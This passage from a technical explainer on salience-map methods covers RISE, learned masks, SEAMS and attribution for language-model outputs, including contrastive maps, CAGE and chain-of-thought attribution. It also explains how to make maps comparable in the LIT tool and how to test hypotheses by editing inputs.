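4. Repeat thousands of times, then average the masks, each weighted by its target score, and correct for how often pixels were visible.

The small grid has 2^49 possible patterns, compared with 2^50,176 for a mask that sets every pixel separately. Enlarging it smoothly avoids sharp edges that could distort the classifier's output.

For "not bad", the same calculation gives "not" the average of 0.8 and 0.3, which is 0.55, and "bad" the average of 0.8 and 0.1, which is 0.45. A third word that never affected the output would score 0.425, the average of all four outputs, so RISE scores are meaningful only relative to the rest of the map. Subtracting 0.425 leaves 0.125 and 0.025, which are half the weights of the equally weighted linear fit, so the two maps would have the same proportions.

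In one photograph of sheep, the classifier ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggested that black sheep were rare in the training data. They also showed failed maps with noisy backgrounds, partly because a few thousand masks are a small sample. They noted that objects of varying sizes make the noise worse.

### Learned masks

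Random masks waste many runs on uninformative combinations. A learned mask instead comes from an optimiser searching for a mask that meets a goal, such as keeping the smallest part of the image that preserves the output. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) distinguishes this smallest sufficient region from the smallest destroying region, whose removal ruins the prediction. In "not bad", the smallest sufficient part is both words, because neither word alone comes close to 0.8. Removing "not" alone destroys the prediction. Keeping both words shows that the prediction needs both, but doesn't measure their interaction.

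Tiny changes to an image can alter a classifier's output, so the search can find a mask that fools the network instead of explaining it. Older methods therefore penalise large and ragged masks. Phang and colleagues trained a second network to produce masks, so a new image needs no search. Their best maps came from training this second network against a changing pool of classifiers, but they caution that such a map shows what any classifier could use and may not adequately explain a particular one.

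A current method is SEAMS, from Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*. It requires gradients, so unlike LIME and RISE it can't work from outputs alone. For each image it optimises a mask M, with a value from 0 to 1 for every pixel, and a budget α, which limits the average of M. The loss is

average of ‖g(altered image) − g(original image)‖² + 2α

where g is the output to preserve, for example a class probability. Each step works as follows:

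1. Scale the mask so that its average matches the budget, then cap its values at 1. Pixels have to compete for the budget, which drives most values close to 0 or 1.
2. Build an altered image from three sources: the original where M is high and, elsewhere, a mixture of a heavily distorted copy and a blurred copy of the same picture. With α = 0.1, a fully removed pixel is 10% distorted copy and 90% blur.
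3. Crop, rotate or recolour the altered image slightly, run the model, and compute the loss.
4. Use the gradient of the loss to adjust the mask and the budget.

Using the distorted copy as filling stops the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring. The result still depends on the filling, and Trędowicz and colleagues describe the region as sufficient only when combined with it.

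The model may use a pixel even if its value in the mask is low. In a picture of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS may keep a single strawberry because one is enough to preserve the output. The masks were fairly stable across random seeds, with an overlap (shared area divided by combined area) of 0.52 to 0.62. But every run starts from the same uniform mask, so this stability doesn't rule out other regions that would preserve the output equally well. The overlap between masks for a vision transformer and a convolutional network was at most 0.13. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two architectures rely on different evidence.

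With only the top 10% of pixels kept and the rest filled in, ViT-B/16 gave the target class an average probability of 74.2% with SEAMS, compared with 56.4% for the next best method. This lead was to be expected because the test closely resembles what SEAMS optimises.

### Cost in model runs

| Method | Input and settings | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 30 words | 31 |
| Occlusion | 224 × 224 image, 64-pixel window moved 8 pixels at a time | 442 |
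| Shapley values, exact | 30 words | about 1.07 billion |
| Shapley values, 100 random orderings | 30 words | about 2,900 |
| LIME | Text, default | 5,000 |
| LIME | Image, default | 1,000 |
| RISE | VGG-16 and ResNet-50 | 4,000 and 8,000 |
| SEAMS | Searches of 50 and 500 steps | 600 and 6,000, each with a backward pass |

By comparison, gradient times input needs one forward and one backward pass, and integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 of each. Run time depends on the model and the hardware. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds for 5,000 runs of a random forest on a laptop, but about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of an Inception image network.

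The masks in LIME and RISE don't depend on one another, so a computer can process many at once. SEAMS has to finish each step before starting the next. Its default is 2,000 steps, but Trędowicz and colleagues used 500 when they compared it with other methods, which took 49.4 seconds per image. A 50-step search took 4.9 seconds and scored 79.6% on the 10% test, compared with 73.1% for the 500-step search, on a set of 100 images. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search leaves fewer pixels in the mask, so there are fewer ranked pixels to choose from in a test that always keeps 10% of the image.

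## Salience for text that a language model writes

The methods described so far explain a single score, such as the logit of a class. A language model makes a separate prediction for every token it writes, so anyone who wants a salience map for an answer has to choose which of its tokens to explain. Earlier tokens in the answer can also receive salience scores, because the model takes them as input when it predicts later ones.

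### Scoring a finished passage

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If each French word is one token, the model made four predictions. The probability of the passage y given the prompt x is their product, so its log-probability is a sum:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

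Suppose the four probabilities were 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.6. The target score for the whole passage is log 0.41 = −0.89. A user who wants to explain only "noir" takes the last term, log 0.6 = −0.51.

Software computes these terms by teacher forcing. It gives the model the prompt followed by the finished passage and reads off, at each position, the probability the model assigns to the next token in the passage. This takes one forward pass for all positions, and the model generates no new text.

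Tokens with a predicted probability p close to 1 add little to the map, because the gradient of log p shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. A map for a long passage therefore mostly shows which inputs influenced the less predictable tokens.

Teacher forcing also hides some of the prompt's influence. Suppose a prompt mentions 3 boxes of 4 apples, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12, so there are 12 apples". Deleting the 4 from the prompt may barely lower the probability of the second "12", since the model can copy it from the calculation. A salience map of the prompt for the second "12" may therefore give the 4 almost no salience, even though the model could not have written the calculation without it.

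### Sequence Salience

Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, describe the part of LIT that draws these maps. Its backend handles three calls:

1. `generate()` takes a prompt and returns one or more responses.
2. `tokenize()` splits a text into tokens.
3. `salience()` takes a prompt, a target passage and a target mask, and returns a score for each preceding token.

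The target mask marks the tokens to explain. To explain "noir", the mask is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. The published code multiplies each token's loss by its mask value and takes the gradient of the result. Using the negative log-probability as the loss doesn't affect gradient norm, but it reverses the sign of gradient times input unless the software corrects for it. The tool offers these two methods because both are fast enough for interactive use. According to PAIR, it works with Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2 without extra code.

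A user can also choose a target passage that the model didn't write, such as a different answer, and see which parts of the prompt would make the model more likely to write it.

A prompt can contain thousands of tokens, so the tool lets the user group them into words, sentences, lines or paragraphs and adds up the scores in each group. Adding up scores favours long groups. For example, a paragraph of 100 tokens, each with a gradient norm of 0.01, gets 1.0, while a sentence of three tokens, each with 0.2, gets 0.6. With gradient times input, positive and negative scores in the same group can also cancel out. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long groups may look more important than their scores imply, but in informal use they found the important groups easy to spot.

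In the paper's main example, a developer is building a feature that advises restaurant guests. The prompt contains three worked examples, each with a guest's tastes, a dish, an analysis and a recommendation. For a guest who can't eat eggs, the model writes that quiche Lorraine contains eggs but is worth trying. The developer selects this recommendation and views the salience of each sentence in the prompt. Salience is high for the analysis in the second example, where a guest who dislikes onions is considering onion soup. That analysis is correct, but the recommendation below it is "You have to try it", probably because of a copying error. The developer corrects the recommendation and runs the test again.

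The developer used the map to find the right example, although it marked the line above the mistake. It is less certain that the mistake caused the bad advice, because Tenney and colleagues show a suitable recommendation only after the developer has also added two written principles to the prompt. In another of their cases, removing some annotations from a maths prompt made the map concentrate on the right numbers, but the model still got the sum wrong.

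### Why one token and not another

Many different things make a word likely. In the sentence "Can you stop the dog from", the word "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", while "dog" favours "barking" over "crying". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found that ordinary maps often give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". Their contrastive maps instead explain why the model chose a token t over an alternative f, which they call the foil. The target score changes from q(t | x) to

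q(t | x) − q(f | x)

where q is the model's output for a token, such as its logit. For gradient times input, each word's contrastive score is simply its score for t minus its score for f. With invented numbers:

| Word | Score for "barking" | Score for "crying" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| from | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

"From" supports both verbs about equally, so its contrastive score is close to zero. For gradient norm, the software has to subtract the two gradients before it measures the length, so the contrastive score is not the difference between the two norms. Contrastive scores are the same whether they are computed from logits or log-probabilities. The softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total, so log p(t) − log p(f) equals the difference between the two logits.

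The map depends on the foil. In Yin and Neubig's example, comparing "barking" with "walking" instead of "crying" brings out "stop".

Yin and Neubig tested contrastive maps on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". Grammar makes "teenagers" the decisive word. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive maps matched such words better overall than ordinary maps, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage was usually larger when the decisive word was further from the prediction. The test assumes that the model used the word that grammar requires, so it measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness. They also report that contrastive maps helped people guess which of two words GPT-2 would choose.

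### An early test on language models

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tested three methods on two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a QRNN, and on a 16-layer transformer. They chose sentences in which the next verb must agree in number with an earlier noun. Nouns with the same number as the verb were cues, and the others were attractors. When the model chose the correct number, a saliency map passed if its highest-scored cue outranked its highest-scored attractor. When the model chose wrongly, the highest-scored attractor had to outrank the highest-scored cue.

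The choice of verb depends on more than grammatical number, so Ding and Koehn replaced each model's last layer with one trained to predict only "singular" or "plural". The table gives the percentage of saliency maps that passed on newspaper sentences, where random scores would pass a little over half the time.

| Method | LSTM | QRNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 45.2 | 46.3 | 55.1 |
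| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 57.5 | 84.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.6 | 69.7 | 73.4 |

They then checked whether maps stayed the same when the model's reasoning should not have changed. In one check they swapped words, such as "nun" and "son" for "woman" and "boy". In the other they trained a smaller model to imitate the original. The correlation between the transformer's maps and those of its 4-layer imitation was 0.57 to 0.69 for SmoothGrad, 0.22 to 0.45 for integrated gradients, and 0.10 to 0.29 for gradient times input. On the QRNN, SmoothGrad's correlation never exceeded 0.15.

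Neither kind of test is enough alone. A method that always marked the last word would be perfectly consistent, and a smaller copy of a model may reach the same answers from different evidence. In one sentence, the copy predicted the right grammatical number, but all three methods marked a singular noun that was not the subject. The methods may have been wrong, or the copy may have relied on the wrong noun. Ding and Koehn concluded that users should test a method on the exact model they want to explain.

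### Layer-wise target propagation

Gradient times input has also done poorly on newer models. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared it with several other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their own method keeps the final dot product but changes the backward pass:

1. Run the model once and store its intermediate values.
2. Start from the target token's unembedding vector, the list of weights that turns the model's last hidden vector into that token's logit.
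3. Carry this vector back through the layers using linear approximations. In attention, half of the weight goes to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. The two branches of each feed-forward layer get half each.
4. Take the dot product of the resulting vector with each token's embedding.

Splitting the weight avoids the double counting that occurred with gradient times input in the earlier attention example. The method uses AttnLRP's approximation for softmax, so its scores don't satisfy completeness.

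The tests measured the probability of the correct next token after replacing the embeddings of some tokens with zeros. "Recovery" keeps only the highest-scoring tokens, and "disruption" removes them. The table gives recovery minus disruption, averaged over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

| Method | Facts (Known 1000) | Reading questions (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
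| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Gradient times input was barely better than chance on facts and film reviews. The new method performed best on all three datasets, though plain attention weights came close on reading questions. Part of each result may reflect how the model handles zero vectors. Jantsch and colleagues report the same ordering on five other models. Their method needs one forward and one backward pass, but storing the intermediate values takes a lot of memory.

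A salience map that starts from one token's logit leaves out words that matter only because they lower the logits of competing tokens. Every step is linear in the starting vector, so starting from the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors would give a contrastive map that includes these words.

### What an attribution has to specify

Two maps of the same answer can differ because they answer different questions. Nguyen argues that scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the user has specified five things, which he calls an attribution contract. For "noir", two contracts might read:

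| Element | Which earlier tokens predicted "noir"? | Which prompt words account for "noir"? |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" |
| Held fixed | Nothing | "Le chien est" |
| Output explained | "noir" | "noir" |
| Generation process | Left to right | Left to right |
| Eligible features | Prompt and "Le chien est" | Prompt only |

The first map may concentrate on "Le chien est", and the second should point to "black". Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to read the first map as if it were the second. For example, when a model invents a fact in a summary, the map might mostly mark the summary's preceding words. The user might then conclude that the source document played no part, although the map doesn't show whether it did.

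Nguyen measured the effect with integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, using 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute score, compared with 25% for the question and 10% for the system prompt. The remaining 36% went to the markers that chat software adds, much of it to the one at the start. When he held the answer's earlier tokens fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two rankings. For gradient norm and gradient times input, holding those tokens fixed would only remove their scores, because the gradients for the prompt stay the same.

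Changing the score also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. The reordering between log-probability and probability is specific to path methods such as integrated gradients, because the probability p varies along the path. At a single input, switching from log-probability to probability multiplies every token's gradient by the same p, so the ranking stays the same.

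OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. This selection can change abruptly as the input moves along the path, and gradients don't capture the jump. The completeness error was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding steps, the usual remedy, didn't reliably reduce it. Using the real input's selection at every step reduced the error to 17% with 200 steps. A large completeness error doesn't make a ranking useless, though, since the rankings computed without this change still beat random ones on 91% of targets in a deletion test.

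The user chooses which question to ask. A contract then determines how to test the answer, which is by changing only the eligible features, keeping the rest fixed, and measuring the same score.

### Carrying influence through reasoning steps

In the apple example, the 4 affects the answer through the calculation. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover such indirect influence with a method called CAGE:

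1. For each generated token or sentence, use any salience method to score everything before it.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their total, so that they add up to 1.
3. Treat each score as the weight of a link from the earlier part to the later one.
4. For every route from a part of the prompt to the answer, multiply the weights along the route, then add up the routes.

If A is the matrix of link weights, the last step is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹. Suppose the calculation gets 0.9 of its weight from the sentence about the boxes and 0.1 from the question, and the answer gets 0.7 from the calculation, 0.1 from the boxes and 0.2 from the question. A map of direct influence ranks the question above the boxes. CAGE also counts influence that passes through the calculation, so it gives the boxes 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and the question 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27.

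Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct maps from five salience methods, on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. On maths problems, they counted how many relevant sentences got roughly an equal share of the score. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40% and a maximum of 134%. Most of the gain came from methods that replace sentences, while with integrated gradients the change ranged from a 6% loss to a 15% gain. Counting this way treats every relevant sentence as equally important to the model, and the irrelevant sentences consisted of the words "Unrelated sentence."

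In a test that removed the highest-scored prompt sentences first, CAGE improved on the direct maps in every reported comparison. The average gain was 16% on the maths problems and 11% on two other datasets. This is better evidence of faithfulness, though some individual gains were very small.

CAGE removes negative scores, so it can't show that a sentence counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping those scores made the results worse. CAGE also gives each link a single weight, so it can't show which part of a step mattered. If a step repeats a price and a name but the answer uses only the price, the source of the name still gets credit.

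In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) score how much each prompt sentence or reasoning step affects each later step. They remove one sentence or step at a time and measure the change in the later steps' log-probabilities. With teacher forcing, a single run per removed part measures the change for every later step. On the maths dataset GSM8K, their scores beat those of an earlier sentence-masking method by up to 15–30%, depending on the model.

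### What a prompt map leaves out

Reasoning models often write long chains of thought before they answer, so much of the prompt's effect on the answer may pass through text that a prompt map holds fixed. Reading the chain of thought doesn't always reveal this effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gave models hints about the answer and separated each hint's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning. Some of the effect passed through the reasoning even when it never mentioned the hint.

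Extending the map to the reasoning text helps only partly, because high scores often fall on tokens with little meaning. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), high scores were concentrated on whitespace and delimiters as well as on the question. The indent token was in the top 5% of scores in 29.5% of its occurrences. The paper suggests that the model may use such tokens to carry information. They could also resemble the start marker in Nguyen's experiment, which receives score without carrying content.

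An early token can affect what a model writes later both directly and through the tokens in between. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) replaced the first token of a model's reasoning with one that usually begins longer reasoning. The remaining reasoning became significantly longer even when all the other tokens already written stayed the same.

CAGE and the method of Wei and colleagues both analyse one finished chain of thought, but the model might have written a different chain if the prompt had been different. Measuring that effect requires editing the prompt and letting the model reason again, preferably several times because its output can vary by chance. This takes far more computation than rescoring a fixed text, but it's the only one of these approaches that would show that the answer in the apple example fails without the 4.

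## Showing several maps side by side

Bastings and colleagues ran a film review through a BERT sentiment classifier and drew four salience maps of it in LIT. The token "eastwood" had the highest score by gradient norm, the lowest by LIME and gradient times input, and a middling score by integrated gradients.

Suppose a developer suspects that the classifier has learned to associate certain names with a label. If she saw only the gradient norm map, she would conclude that the name dominated the prediction. Gradient times input or LIME alone would suggest that the name counted against the label, and integrated gradients alone would suggest that it did not stand out. Bastings and colleagues point out that if she saw all four maps, she would probably be unsure whether the review supports her suspicion or contradicts it.

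Some of this conflict may come only from how the scores are ranked. Gradient norm has no sign, while the lowest score in a signed map is usually strongly negative. If "eastwood" had a score of −0.9 and every other token scored between −0.3 and 0.5, it would rank last by signed score but first by absolute value, which would agree with gradient norm. The middling score from integrated gradients would still need another explanation. A user therefore has to remove differences caused by settings and display before interpreting a disagreement between maps.

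### LIT's Salience Maps panel

The panel shows one selected example, with a separate map for each method that the model supports. It colours each piece of text by its score, and hovering over a piece displays the exact value, according to LIT's *UI Guide*. Each method has an "autorun" box that, when ticked, makes LIT recompute the map whenever the user selects another example, so it makes sense to leave it unticked for slow methods such as LIME.

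| Method | Input | What the model must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Text | Tokens and their gradients |
| Gradient times input | Text | Tokens, embeddings and gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Text | The same, plus a way to run on altered embeddings |
| LIME | Text | Predictions for altered texts |
| Integrated gradients, guided and blur integrated gradients, XRAI | Images | Gradients for every colour channel of every pixel, plus a way to run on images supplied as arrays |

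If a model returns no gradients, LIME is the only choice for text. LIME needs the model's output for new texts, so it is also unavailable if LIT only looks up stored predictions.

The current version of LIT, 1.3.1, was released on 20 December 2024 (Google, *lit-nlp 1.3.1*, 2024). PAIR still describes LIT's image support as preliminary.

According to LIT's tutorial *Salience Maps for Text*, the user can set between 5 and 100 steps for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, so LIT's upper limit may be too low for some models. The user can also choose whether to normalise the scores. Normalised scores no longer add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, so the user has to turn normalisation off to check completeness.

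### Making the maps comparable

All the maps should explain the same class. In a two-class model the two probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. When the maps explain a probability, switching the class reverses every sign in the gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME maps but doesn't change the gradient norm map.

The LIT tutorial shows a sentence for which gradient times input gave only negative scores, the opposite of what the other methods found. It treats this as a failure of gradient times input on that type of model. That may be right, since the method also did poorly on BERT in tests where the important words were known. But a mismatched class would also reverse the signs, so it's worth ruling that out first.

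Two models may give maps of different classes for the same photograph, and the mismatch is easy to overlook. This can happen when the developer hasn't set a target class, because each model then returns gradients for the class it scores highest. PAIR asks that the model's output include the class used, so the user can check.

The maps should also explain the same kind of score. Under PAIR's instructions, a classifier returns probabilities, and LIME fits these. The developer's own code computes the gradients and may use the logit instead, so two maps in the same panel can explain different scores.

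Bastings and colleagues found that, among the gradient methods, choosing between the logit and the probability made much difference only for integrated gradients, where the probability changes along the path.

Other tools can also differ in the target score. AllenNLP's *simple_gradient* uses the gradient of the loss. The loss falls as the probability of the target label rises, so a signed score computed from its gradient has the opposite meaning from one computed from the class score.

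The methods also score different units of text. Gradient methods score the pieces that the model's tokenizer produces. The tutorial explains that LIME drops or masks whole words, which LIT gets by splitting the text at spaces and punctuation, although PAIR calls them tokens. The tutorial warns that the two kinds of score are often not comparable.

Suppose the tokenizer splits a word into three pieces with scores of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, while LIME gives the whole word one score. There are several ways to combine the pieces:

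| Rule | Score for the word |
|---|---|
| Sum | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.1 |
| Largest size | 0.5 |

If a neighbouring one-piece word has a score of 0.4, it outranks the three-piece word by sum or mean but not by largest size.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, summing the scores of a word's pieces gives the best match to LIME, which removes the whole word. Gradient times input estimates the effect of zeroing a piece, so the sum estimates the effect of zeroing all three. Integrated gradients scores are shares of one total, so they can also be added.

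Gradient norms combine differently, as the square root of the sum of their squares. If two pieces have norms of 0.3 and 0.4, the gradient for both embeddings together has a norm of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, not 0.7.

Normalisation can make the same scores look stronger or weaker. Here are three ways to normalise the scores 4, −4 and 1:

| Divide by | First score | Second score | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|
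| Largest size, 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Sum of the sizes, 9 | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Length of the vector, √33 | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.17 |

The order and proportions are the same in both maps, but the colours in the second are less than half as strong. A viewer could easily conclude that the evidence from one method was much weaker.

The choice of divisor matters even more when the texts differ in length. If 40 tokens all have the same positive score, dividing by the largest gives each of them 1, while dividing by the sum gives each 0.025. LIT's signed scores run from −1 to 1, but that range doesn't identify the divisor, because all three divisors keep scores within it.

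The last thing to match is the colour scale. LIT shows unsigned scores in purple, with darker shades for higher scores. For signed scores, it uses red for negative and green for positive. Zennit, another library of attribution methods, by default uses red for positive and blue for negative. Because red has opposite meanings in the two tools, someone who switches between them can misread the sign of a score.

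A poor combination of normalisation and colours can also suggest a pattern that isn't in the scores. Zennit's *Visualizing Results* shows this with an artificial image whose values run from −0.5 to 1. The default setting rescales the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, so zero becomes 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, which is pale blue on a scale from blue through white to red. The map then looks mostly negative, although a large part of the blue area has scores at or slightly above zero.

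Using the same limit on both sides, here −1 and 1, fixes this by placing zero at white. For unsigned scores, a scale from white to one colour works better, with white fixed at zero.

These details matter because viewers may not question the maps. The LIT tutorial warns that people tend to trust salience values too much and that they misuse methods they believe they understand.

### Extreme pixels and overlays

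A few extreme pixels can determine how a whole image map looks. If four pixels have scores of 100, 5, 3 and 1, dividing by the largest gives 1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, so three of them are almost invisible. Capping the scores at 5 before dividing gives 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The weaker pixels are now visible, but the first two look identical even though one score is 20 times the other.

Zennit lets the user set such limits by hand. A fixed limit makes sense when comparing two images under one method, because the same colour then means the same score. Different methods produce scores of different sizes, so a shared percentile makes more sense for comparing them, such as the 99th, which Smilkov and colleagues used. Limits for signed maps have to be symmetric. Setting only a lower limit of zero would remove all evidence against the class.

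Placing a map over the photograph makes it easier to see which object a bright area covers, but the photograph also affects the brightness. At 50% opacity, each displayed value is the average of the map and the photograph. A pixel with a salience of 0.8 over a dark spot of 0.1 appears as 0.45, while one with a salience of 0.2 over a bright spot of 0.9 appears as 0.55, so the less salient pixel looks brighter. Showing the map and the photograph side by side avoids this.

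XRAI ranks regions, so its values can't be compared directly with the pixel scores from integrated gradients. The user can instead show the top 10% of the image area under each method and see where the selections overlap.

### From a map to an edit

Once the maps are comparable, users can draw on them to form a hypothesis about the model and test it by editing the input. The LIT tutorial does this with a negative review that criticises an actress, to examine whether her gender makes the classifier more likely to label the review negative.

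Gradient norm and integrated gradients gave substantial scores to "actress" and "her", while LIME gave them small negative ones. Other words, including "hampered" and "lifetime-channel", scored higher. According to the tutorial, the positive scores from both gradient methods suggest that gender increased the model's confidence in its negative label. Only integrated gradients supports this, because gradient norm is never negative.

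The tutorial then changes "actress" to "actor" and "her" to "his". The label stays the same, and the confidence and salience scores don't change much. The tutorial concludes that the model isn't showing sexist behaviour, at least for this example.

The high scores could still be correct despite this result, because integrated gradients normally compares "actress" with a zero vector, whereas the edit compares it with "actor". If both words push the prediction towards "negative" by the same amount, "actress" can have a high score even though the swap has no effect. The edit tests the effect of gender more directly than the maps do.

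It still leaves several ways for gender to matter:

- The confidence may have been too high to show an effect. If an edit lowers a logit from 5 to 4 in a model with a sigmoid output, the probability falls only from 0.993 to 0.982. The same change from 1 to 0 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.50. Recording the logit as well would reveal the effect in both cases.
- Both words changed at once, so their effects could have cancelled out. Changing one word at a time would show this.
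- Other clues to gender remained. Lifetime is an American television channel long marketed to women, so "lifetime-channel" may itself carry such a clue.
- The model may treat other reviews differently.

An edit that changes the prediction is easier to interpret. In the original paper on LIT, Tenney and colleagues examined a classifier's negative label for "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." In the maps, "not" and "ultimate" appeared important. Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive, so the output depended on both words. The second edit also suggests that the model combined them, since "not the worst" gave a positive result.

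The tutorial's other example, "a sometimes tedious film", shows why the target class has to stay fixed between edits. In LIT, the user can pin the original sentence and see its maps next to those of each edited version.

| Edit | Prediction | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Negative | "sometimes" positive | "sometimes" strongly positive |
| "sometimes" to "often" | Negative | "often" negative, similar size | Little change |
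| "tedious" to "exciting" | Positive, very confident | "sometimes" negative | "sometimes" weakly positive |

Changing both words gave a slightly more confident positive prediction and strong positive scores from LIME and integrated gradients. The gradient norm map was less conclusive throughout.

The tutorial explains the LIME scores by the meaning of the words. For example, it attributes the negative score of "often" to the way the word strengthens "tedious". This makes sense only if LIME was explaining the positive class, because in a map of the negative class, a word that strengthens "tedious" should score above zero.

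The tutorial labels the two "tedious" sentences negative and the two "exciting" ones positive. According to PAIR's documentation, the label field supplies the class to explain. If the gradient maps followed those labels, they would switch from explaining the negative class to explaining the positive one halfway through the comparison. The change in the integrated gradients score for "sometimes" might then reflect the new target class rather than the new word. Selecting the positive class for all four sentences would remove this ambiguity.

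Even with a fixed class, a good linguistic explanation of the scores doesn't test them. LIME's positive score for "sometimes" implies that deleting the word would make the positive class less likely. Running the model on "a tedious film" would test this directly.

LIT can also create edited examples automatically. Its word replacer replaces a chosen word in every selected example, or throughout the dataset if the user has selected nothing. A developer could change "actress" to "actor" in every review, then check the average change in the logit and the number of labels that flip. Pronouns need more care because "her" can correspond to "his" or "him". The tool can produce both versions, but the user has to discard the ungrammatical one.

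Another generator, HotFlip, uses gradients to find the most influential token and replaces it with one that has the opposite influence. A flipped label shows that replacing one token can change the prediction. But it is weak evidence that the original token was important, because HotFlip chooses the replacement for its effect.

Results for a group of sentences can reveal a bias that editing one sentence might miss, because the edit may make no difference in that sentence. Tenney and colleagues used LIT to examine a model that decides whom a pronoun refers to. They selected sentences about occupations in which fewer than a quarter of workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model was correct 83% of the time for male pronouns but 37.5% for female ones.

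### Looking for patterns across many maps

Looking through thousands of maps by hand is impractical, and a few examples may be unrepresentative. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, group texts whose maps highlight similar words:

1. Compute a salience map for every text. They used gradient norm.
2. Turn each map into a list with one entry per token in the model's vocabulary. If a token occurs several times in a text, keep the score with the largest size.
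3. Keep the five highest entries and set the rest to zero.
4. Divide the list by its length as a vector, so that texts with larger raw scores don't dominate.
5. Group similar lists with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and read off the tokens with the highest average score in each group.

For example, if the tokens "3" and "10" have scores of 0.6 and 0.8 in one review and 1.2 and 1.6 in another, and all other entries are zero, the two reviews get the same list. A third review with nonzero scores only on "boring" and "dull" shares no nonzero entries with them, so it will probably end up in a different group.

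LIT includes a basic version of this method. The user selects some examples or the whole dataset, chooses any of the token-based methods, and gets the top tokens for each cluster.

Ebert and colleagues first tested the approach on short film reviews to which they had added artificial word pairs that determined the label. One of three clusters contained exactly the 227 test reviews that included such a pair and that the model had assigned to a particular class. Clustering BERT's summary vectors worked equally well here.

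The results differed on ordinary film reviews. Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 IMDb reviews that BERT had classified as negative and divided them into five clusters. Four had top words such as "terrible" and "boring". The fifth, with 5% of the reviews, had the top tokens "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". These reviews contained ratings such as "3 out of 10", which reveal the label without the rest of the text.

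About 98% of the reviews in that cluster contained a numerical rating, but the cluster included only half of the 245 reviews that had one. Most of the ones it missed had at most one digit among their five highest-scored tokens. With the alternatives that didn't use salience, including BERT's summary vectors, at most 16% of the reviews in the best cluster had a rating.

A cluster of ratings doesn't show that the model relies on them, so the next step is again to edit the input, this time across many texts. Ebert and colleagues did this with a classifier that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia. They found the ten terms with the highest average salience in toxic training comments and inserted each one at a random position in 10,000 non-toxic comments. They also masked the terms in toxic test comments and repeated both experiments with two other lists of terms.

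| Source of the terms | Average rise in toxic probability after insertion | Average fall after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Average salience | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Statistical association with the toxic label | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Earlier list of identity terms | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The salience list was therefore better than word statistics from the training data at identifying terms the model was sensitive to. Averages can still miss problems in individual cases. For example, identity terms had little effect overall, but the model gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a 0.85 probability of being toxic.

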